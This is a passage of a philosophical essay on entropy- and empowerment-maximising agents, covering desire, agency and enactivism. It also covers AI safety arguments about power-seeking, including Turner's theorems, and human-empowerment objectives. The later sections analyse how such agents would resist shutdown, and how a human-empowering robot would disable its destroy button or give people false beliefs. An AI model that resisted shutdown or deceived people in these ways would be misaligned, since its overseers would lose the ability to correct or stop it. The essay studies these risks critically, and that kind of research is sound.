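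A well-fed MOP agent, however, chooses almost evenly among its nine actions, so any sequence of ten moves has a probability of about $9^{-10}$ even if we know its objective. The table predicts the moves just as well, so watching the agent wander gives us no evidence that it has a goal.

The same method can distinguish some goals. Suppose ten copies of an agent reach the junction described earlier, and all enter the room with four actions. MOP agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ would do this 98% of the time. Survival-reward agents choosing at random between the two safe rooms would do it once in 1,024 times. But agents that received $\ln k$ as an ordinary reward would do it too. On Dennett's view, if two descriptions predict everything equally well, there is no hidden fact about which goal the agent really has.

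Prediction is a reasonable standard for goal-directed behaviour, and it fits well with James's blocked-route test. It is less convincing as a test of whether a goal is the agent's own, because it ignores how the behaviour came about. By this standard, a network that had only learned to copy a MOP agent's movements would have the same goals as the original.

### What a MOP agent would desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a creature desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring that thing about. If a MOP agent's model of the world counts as its beliefs, then on this theory the agent desires food when hungry and stops desiring it when full. But the theory seems to imply desires where there are none. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses Warren Quinn's example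 of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that Radioman wants the radios on. A MOP agent's disposition to vary its actions looks rather similar.

Timothy Schroeder's theory avoids this problem by defining desire in terms of learning. A creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In mammals, Schroeder locates this learning in a brain system that releases dopamine. As Pober explains, the system compares expected and actual reward, and the difference makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile causes his brain to send a positive learning signal, he desires it, perhaps as a sign of the approval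 he wants for its own sake.

On this theory, the MOP agent in the four rooms desires nothing, even when it has 5 units of energy left and heads for food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed its policy from a complete model of its world, so it had nothing to learn. The MOP quadruped is a better candidate for having desires. Its critic adjusted its estimates whenever they differed from the entropy and future value that followed an action, which is reward-based learning with $-\ln\pi$ as the reward.

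Reaching food can also produce a learning signal in the quadruped, because a fed agent can expect more entropy. But according to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder counts a desire as intrinsic only if its object can keep producing the signal without being associated with anything else. If food stopped restoring energy, the quadruped would eventually learn to ignore it, so food is only a means.

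Open futures are also only a means for this agent, because it earns entropy only when it acts. Its intrinsic desire is to act unpredictably now. An agent that learned from the empowerment of each state it reached would instead desire open futures for their own sake, whether or not it ever used them.

Someone could dispute this conclusion by denying that the quadruped represents its own unpredictability. The training program calculates $-\ln\pi$, but the network that moves the legs does not use it. If so, the quadruped learns without desiring anything, and Schroeder's theory does not specify what it wants.

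Schroeder treats human hunger much as MOP does. Desires for food come and go with appetite, so he regards them as serving permanent, unconscious desires to keep blood sugar and other quantities near set levels. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely doesn't want it only as a means to keeping those levels steady. A state's biological function need not be what the creature wants. This is also a good objection to MOP as an account of animal desires. Even if thirst exists because it keeps an animal able to move, a thirsty animal may want water for its own sake.

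Pober proposes changing Schroeder's theory to identify desires with what the reward system predicts will be rewarding, instead of what the system treats as rewarding once received. On Schroeder's version, the quadruped desires varied action from its first step, because it is already set up to learn from such action. On Pober's version, it acquires the desire as its critic learns to expect entropy.

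If dopamine rewarded animals for acting unpredictably, Schroeder's theory would imply that they desire to act unpredictably, as the quadruped does. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine might do this. They cite a study of mice exploring an open arena without reward, in which spontaneous bursts of dopamine coincided at random with movements such as rearing or running. A mouse was then more likely to repeat the movement, and its later movement sequences became more varied. The reviewers think the dopamine may signal how surprising a movement is. But if the bursts coincide with movements at random, they can't track which movements were unlikely.

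### Learning and agency

An agent might act for the sake of a goal even if it has no desires in Schroeder's sense. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learners can be agents but systems trained by supervised learning can't. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network that learns to label images by training on images that come with the correct labels. Its labels have no effect on which image it sees next. DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games, can learn to make a move because of the points it makes available later, even though the move earns nothing now.

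Butlin's definition has two conditions. First, learning must be part of the process that leads the system to give different outputs for different inputs. Second, that process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must function "to promote a specific form of feedback" over time.

The quadruped clearly learns which movements lead to better states. It is less clear whether the quadruped promotes a form of feedback, because action entropy comes from the agent's own policy, whereas a game score comes from the environment. This seems a minor obstacle, because DQN differs from AlexNet in learning to reach states from which it can score more, and the quadruped likewise learns to reach states from which it can gain more entropy.

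Butlin excludes systems that plan with a model supplied by a programmer, since they don't learn and have little autonomy. By his account, the MOP prey that leads its predator round an obstacle is therefore not an agent, although it would be one if it had learned the manoeuvre by trial and error. He also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, in which the state never changes and a program learns which of several actions gives the most reward. The world with one state and two actions, which gave the clearest example of a goal that no Markov reward can express, is a bandit problem, so a program that learned to mix its actions there would not be an agent by Butlin's account.

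A network that copies a reinforcement learner isn't an agent either, however good the copy, because its training didn't depend on the results of its actions. But a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its training stops, because its actions still result from the right kind of process. Butlin differs here from Schroeder, whose theory implies that the quadruped would lose its desires when it could no longer learn.

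Butlin builds on a theory by Fred Dretske, which also requires learning. Dennett objected that evolution or design might establish the same connection between a creature's situation and its behaviour as learning does. Butlin replies that thermostats and some plants would then count as agents, but he accepts that the learning requirement needs more defence. That requirement is easier to defend as a condition for having one's own goals than for goal-directed behaviour. The prey's manoeuvre works just as well when designers supply the model, but then the designers, rather than the prey, have learned how the world behaves.

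Other accounts give more weight to foresight. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, so a system could count as an agent without reward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

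These accounts differ on which systems in the experiments qualify as agents. The table is based on the assumptions that entropy and empowerment can replace feedback and that using a supplied model is enough for foresight.

| | Has desires (Schroeder) | Is an agent (Butlin, 2022) | Models the outcomes of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOP agent in the four rooms | No | No | Yes |
| MOP quadruped in training | Yes | Yes | No |
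| Empowerment agent that learned how its pendulum moved | No | Yes | Yes |

The pendulum agent learned to predict its world and used those predictions to choose actions, much like R-Max, a reward-based program that Butlin counts as an agent. But high empowerment never reinforced any of the pendulum agent's actions, so it lacks desires in Schroeder's sense.

### Does a chain of goals need one end?

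Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that an animal ultimately pursues a single objective, which never changes and which all its drives and goals serve. They argue against explaining varied behaviour with several reward functions, such as one for food and one for money, each active at different times, because something must then decide which function is active. If that is another reward function, something must decide when it applies, and so on without end. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary person inside the head who would need another person inside their own head.

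The argument shows that every chain of goals has to stop, but not that they all stop in the same place. Someone may go to the shop to buy flour, and buy flour to bake a cake for a friend. The same person may practise scales to play a sonata. The first chain may end with the friend's pleasure and the second with the music. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with a similar argument for a single highest good, and philosophers have long debated whether it too infers a single end from the fact that every chain has an end.

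Someone with several final ends may still need a way to choose between them, as a defender of the argument could point out, but a rule for choosing doesn't have to be a goal. Suppose an animal always attends to its greatest need, and is 6 units short of water and 4 units short of food. It drinks until it needs food more, then eats. Nothing else has to decide which need it acts on. We could say the animal has a single objective, to keep its largest shortage small, but this only restates the rule. The review itself describes a theory in which drives compete directly to produce behaviour, with no objective above them.

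Even if there has to be one final objective, the regress argument gives no reason to choose path entropy. Moreno-Bote and colleagues say that the overarching objective could be survival. A single fixed reward function would also end the regress. The researchers reject such a function for other reasons, mainly that it leads to repetitive behaviour, but then the case against reward rests on how animals behave, not on the regress argument. An evolutionary explanation can also end the regress, because it gives a cause of the final objective rather than a further goal.

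A single objective also has a drawback, which the same review illustrates with a gambler who finds a roulette table with countless possible bets. A MOP gambler would keep playing forever because each spin offers so many choices. The gambler might stop to eat, but only because starving would end the game. A gambler who also cared about a friend would have a reason to leave unrelated to being able to play again. The reviewers call such examples caricatures and list others for reward maximisation, free-energy minimisation and the pursuit of information.

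### Norms from self-maintenance

Even a single final objective might not be the agent's own. Enactive theories, which treat perception and thought as activities of a living body, hold that an organism's standards of success come from its need to stay alive. An animal has to keep acting or it will die, whereas a rock or an ordinary machine can exist without doing anything. On this view, neither an entropy formula nor a reward function written into a program can give it goals of its own.

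As Guckelsberger and Salge explain in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed two requirements for an enactive artificial agent. It must generate its own identity as a system, which they call constitutive autonomy. It must also be adaptive, adjusting its behavior in relation to the limits within which it can survive.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment can help meet both. An agent with no empowerment can't recover its influence on the world, so they treat zero empowerment as a form of death. Energy is a less reliable sign, because a robot with a full battery can still be switched off. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to go on doing so, and they compare this circular process to how a living thing maintains itself.

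Their case for adaptivity is the more convincing one. Suppose an agent is crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. Near the edge, it is more likely to fall, so its actions have less reliable effects. Its empowerment drops before it falls, which gives it a reason to move back towards the middle. It can therefore respond to degrees of danger even if the only possible outcomes are survival and death.

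Equating zero empowerment with death is harder to accept. An agent in the middle of the noisy room has zero short-horizon empowerment, but it could drift through a doorway by chance and regain control. A patient under anaesthetic can't act for hours, yet their body continues to maintain itself. Control is also possible without self-maintenance. An agent that needs no food has plenty of empowerment in an open grid, but it has nothing to maintain.

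Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximising empowerment doesn't create a precarious existence. They also assume that a boundary between the agent and the world already exists, much as Kiefer argues that MOP does. These concessions do not answer the main enactive objection. In a simulation, the program continues to exist whether or not the agent maintains its empowerment.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, want to make an agent more like an organism by exposing more of it to harm. In most simulations, the agent's senses, its range of actions and the algorithm that selects its policy lie outside the simulated world, so nothing in it can damage them. They suggest simulations in which low energy blurs an agent's vision, damage disables its joints, or injuries alter the network that controls it. Some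 states would also be fatal, with no reset.

Such an agent would have to maintain itself, and Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that over long periods this requires it to seek empowerment, which means keeping its options open. In MOP, by contrast, an agent survives in order to act in varied ways. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite MOP agents as support because these agents head straight for food when their energy is low, but both theories predict this behavior.

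The two theories differ about the room where an agent would live forever but could take only one action. A MOP agent that counts only action entropy values this room no more than death, while an agent whose goal is to persist has no reason to leave. Self-maintenance therefore leads to empowerment only in a world where unexpected things can go wrong, as Christov-Moore and colleagues assume. They don't claim that simulated damage would be enough to give an agent a real stake in its survival. A designer still decides what counts as such damage, just as the designer of a MOP agent decides what counts as death.

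Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses come from the agent itself. A controller can measure its distance from a target, and a reinforcement learner can also evaluate an action by its later consequences, but in both cases someone else sets the standard. Intrinsic motivation and active inference come closer to an agent-centred standard, but Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". This concession is notable because Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis.

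MOP fits this middle position well. The quadruped evaluates its actions by their consequences for its own future choices, and no designer has to score each result. But it didn't produce that standard or the limits on its body. A defender could reply that animals didn't choose their standards either, because evolution shaped them. On the enactive view, though, an animal's standards depend on what keeps it alive now, whatever their history. An animal that ignores them dies, while a MOP agent that acts predictably accumulates less entropy but is otherwise unharmed. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent should mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in working order.

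### Whether anything matters to the agent

On the enactive view, something can matter to an organism because its existence is at stake, even if it feels nothing. But many people who ask whether something matters to an agent want to know whether anything feels good or bad to it. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, sets out conditions for such feelings. A state has to be conscious, pick out something such as an action, a stimulus or an imagined situation, and motivate the agent to pursue or avoid it. It should probably motivate the agent by informing further thought, not by causing an action directly.

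Butlin argues against the idea that only living, self-maintaining systems can have good and bad experiences. Animals have such experiences in connection with reproduction, which doesn't keep the individual animal alive. Butlin also holds that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks feeling requires self-maintenance, but it doesn't affect the enactive claim about whose standards an agent follows.

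Current MOP agents do poorly on these conditions, even leaving consciousness aside. A reward changes a simple network's connections only after the network has processed its input, so Butlin concludes that the network isn't evaluating that input as good or bad. The same applies to the quadruped's entropy bonus. Butlin also thinks DQN's estimates of how good each action is are more like feelings of motivation than like good or bad experiences, because they come at the end of evaluation. The four-room agent is similar, since it turns the values of its actions straight into probabilities.

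AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, comes closer. It simulates future positions, rates them with a separate network and uses the ratings to choose its move. A MOP agent could do the same with simulated situations, rating each by the entropy it could expect from that point on. It might then satisfy the conditions about evaluation and motivation, but its ratings would be feelings only if it were conscious. Neither entropy nor empowerment measures consciousness.

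## What such agents would do to and for people

An agent that maximises its own entropy or empowerment will try to keep operating and preserve its freedom of action, which may harm people. AI safety researchers have long expected similar behaviour from reward maximisers. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

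### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this thesis into a theorem about Markov decision processes. The junction with three exits illustrates the theorem. One exit leads to the larger room, which has four places where the agent can stay forever. Another leads to the smaller room, which has two, and the third switches the agent off permanently. Each of these seven final states has a different reward, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward.

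Across all possible arrangements of the seven rewards among the states, the highest reward falls in the larger room in 4/7 of cases, in the smaller room in 2/7 and on the off state in 1/7. Six arrangements in seven therefore give a reward maximiser a reason to avoid the off state, although none rewards it for having options. In the remaining seventh, it switches itself off. A MOP agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses the three exits in the same proportions, but it varies its choice from visit to visit, while each reward maximiser always takes the same exit.

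The theorem compares two sets of futures. If swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many arrangements of any reward function's values across states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For this to hold at every discount factor, the futures must match step by step, and the agent must be able to reach each set only through the action that leads to it. Few environments meet these conditions. The result applies more widely to average reward, because then only the states where the agent ends up matter. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available.

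Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one toy world, they show that at least three-quarters of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. They suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average value an agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling the result. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, a room with two places to stay 0.67, and a room with four 0.8. But more power isn't always better for a particular reward function. In another example, one action leads to a power of 0.75 and another to 0.67, yet the second action is best for two-thirds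 of reward functions.

### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner has since written on the website turntrout that the focus on optimal policies is misleading for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

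In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem gives little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. An agent might resist shutdown or keep its options open without trying to take over. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting arrangements of rewards. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled that person's values among the four outcomes, most arrangements would favour a crime. This doesn't make a crime likely, because people don't acquire their values at random. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer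 research, it answered no. That answer is weak evidence about how such a system would act, since a model can describe good conduct without following it.

Thorstad makes a similar point about environments with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 places to stay, it contains the highest reward in 100 of every 106 arrangements. If most agents would therefore go there, designers could easily retire a dangerous one. But if agents would stay away because a sensible agent values all those states about equally, we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

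Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which option gives it more power. A hammer and a saw, for instance, each make some things possible that the other doesn't. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

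These are good reasons not to predict a trained system's behaviour from a count of reward functions. The theorem is more useful as a warning to designers that a badly chosen reward may well give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, even if the reward has nothing to do with survival.

### When power is the end

The objections are much weaker if the agent maximises its own empowerment or entropy, because the designer has then given it a power-seeking objective, and how likely training is to produce one no longer matters. Such an agent has no other goal to give up power for, whereas a reward maximiser will give up power when doing so serves its goal. At the junction, the off state has an empowerment of 0, compared with 1 bit and 2 bits for the two rooms, so an empowerment maximiser never chooses it, and a far-sighted MOP agent almost never does.

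Dreamland would work too well on a MOP agent. If the agent had 100 actions there, it would seek out the off switch and press it. To make the agent indifferent to the switch, the designer would have to match the number of actions in Dreamland to the number elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prefers a room with five actions to one with four by more than seven to one, so even a small mismatch would make it seek or avoid the switch.

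How strongly such an agent resists shutdown also depends on how far ahead it looks. An empowerment agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to stop an engineer who is still 20 steps from the plug. A far-sighted MOP agent would lose little from a short pause, but it would lose everything if nobody turned it back on.

Such an agent has no reason to harm people who don't affect its options, and it may protect people who increase them. But its objective gives no weight to what people want. When two empowerment agents were joined by a tendon, for example, the stronger one usually left the other's pendulum hanging. A MOP agent with a positive $\beta$ might value people's freedom as it valued its pet's, but only while they remained unpredictable. These objectives may be useful for modelling animals or animating game characters, but they are a poor choice for a capable agent that people may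 need to stop.

### Maximising other people's empowerment

If options help with almost any goal, an agent could help people by giving them more options, even without knowing what they want. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that most people would like more wealth, health, power and future options, whatever their values, so an AI that maximised humanity's empowerment would serve most of their long-term aims without anyone having to write them down.

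Researchers have tried the idea on a small scale in a video game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a player exploring a dungeon. It chooses the action that maximises

$$0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^P] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^T] + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^C]$$

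Here $\mathfrak{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^C$ is the companion's own. The middle term, $\mathfrak{E}^T$, measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player senses, so it keeps the companion where it can help.

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player. If it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of a room, but the middle term of its objective made it follow the player down a narrow corridor. When enemies threatened both of them and the player was one hit from death, the companion sacrificed itself.

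The researchers had to adjust the formula in two ways. The companion looked only two moves ahead, so it ignored injuries that would become fatal later. To correct this, the researchers made injured characters' actions less reliable. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire because its forecasts included the player shooting it, so the researchers removed player actions that were likely to kill it from those forecasts. An assistant with the same rule would have no reason to guard against its user switching it off, because it would never predict that. The evidence is limited, since the researchers chose the weights by experiment and judged the behaviour in a few scenarios.

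Du and colleagues tested a related method with real users in *AvE* (2020). Their assistant adds a measure of the person's empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning. It clears a path, then lets the person reach the goal without further help. It couldn't outperform an assistant that knew the goal, but it could help when the goal was hard to infer.

To save computation, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with another measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes it as the variance of the final states reached under a random policy. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. In a corridor of five cells, someone who always ends up at one end or the other, with equal probability, scores twice as high as someone who is equally likely to end up in any cell.

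Vivek Myers and colleagues took another approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant learns which future states a person may be trying to reach, given their current action, and increases their ability to reach those states in particular. It worked in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, and in harder versions of Du and colleagues' obstacle gridworld. The method uses some evidence about what the person wants, though it doesn't model their reward.

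### A formula for sharing power

Heitzig and Potham want a robot to manage the power of a whole population. They developed their 2025 proposal further in August 2026, when Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived the formulas from a list of axioms. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and the robot doesn't guess which goal a person actually has. If $C_h^g$ is person $h$'s discounted chance of reaching goal $g$, the person's power and the population's combined power are

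$$I_h = \log_2\sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\zeta$ gives extra weight to reliability. If $\zeta = 2$ and we ignore discounting, two goals that a person is certain to be able to reach are worth 1 bit. Four goals that the person has an even chance of reaching are worth 0 bits, because each contributes a quarter to the sum, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

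The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective protects people with little power. The 2025 paper uses $\xi = 1$. At that value, if two people have 1 bit each and the robot takes away one person's last choice, no increase in the other's power can make up for it. The protection weakens in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can take away one person's last choice and exactly offset the loss by raising the other two to 2 bits each. To protect that person against any gains to a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

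The robot's long-term objective combines present and future power. Let $P_k$ be the population's combined power $k$ steps from now, and let $D_k = 2^{-\eta P_k}$, which is large when people have little power. Then

$$L = -\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[(D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \dots)^{\rho}\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the robot's discount factor. A larger $\eta$ makes the robot spread power more evenly over time, and a larger $\rho$ makes it avoid uncertainty. The robot favours actions that lead to higher $L$ but doesn't always take the one with the highest, partly in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

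Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot will limit how many options it offers, because people sometimes choose the wrong one. In their model, a person with rationality $\beta_h$ picks the intended option from a menu of $k$ with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h}+k-1)$, and the best menu has about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers 19 options and the person picks the right one 53% of the time. That is a low success rate for a robot meant to avoid overwhelming people, though plain empowerment would favour an even longer menu. With $\zeta = 10$, the robot would offer two options and the person would be right 95% of the time.

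The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

The least reassuring prediction is that a robot able to disable its own pause and destroy buttons would usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would leave the pause button working unless it expected people to press the buttons too often or thought its help added a great deal to their power. Making people's power the objective, instead of the robot's own, therefore doesn't remove the resistance to shutdown. The resistance now depends on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness, and people most need an off switch when that estimate is wrong. The robot might also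 give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a simulated person's path. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Plain empowerment would probably favour opening the door too, because an open door lets the person reach more cells. With only one person and no off switch, the experiment could not test the predictions about fairness and shutdown. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

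### Wanting something in particular

An agent that cared only about people's options would disapprove of an expensive dinner, because someone who spends $100 on a meal has fewer options afterwards than someone who keeps the money, however good the meal was. Cannell accepts this objection and claims only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people value. The short-term part would need a separate model, which Cannell expects to be much easier to build.

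But people also give up options for long-term reasons. They marry, have children, make promises and throw away their cigarettes, often to rule out the alternatives. Heitzig and Potham's robot allows some of this, since it eventually obeys an irreversible command because the person could never achieve their goal otherwise. But after the person has committed, the objective gives the robot a reason to restore the lost options. It might keep cigarettes within reach of someone who had quit, unless it predicted that smoking would leave them with fewer options in the long run.

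More options can also make an activity less worthwhile. A climber may not want a cable car to the summit, even though nobody would have to use it. People with more power can do more damage by mistake, especially if an agent gives them abilities faster than they learn to use them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would help with the dinner and the cigarettes, but it would bring back the problem of working out what people want. If the robot gave nearly all the weight to the wrong goal, it would have little reason to preserve the person's ability to pursue any other.
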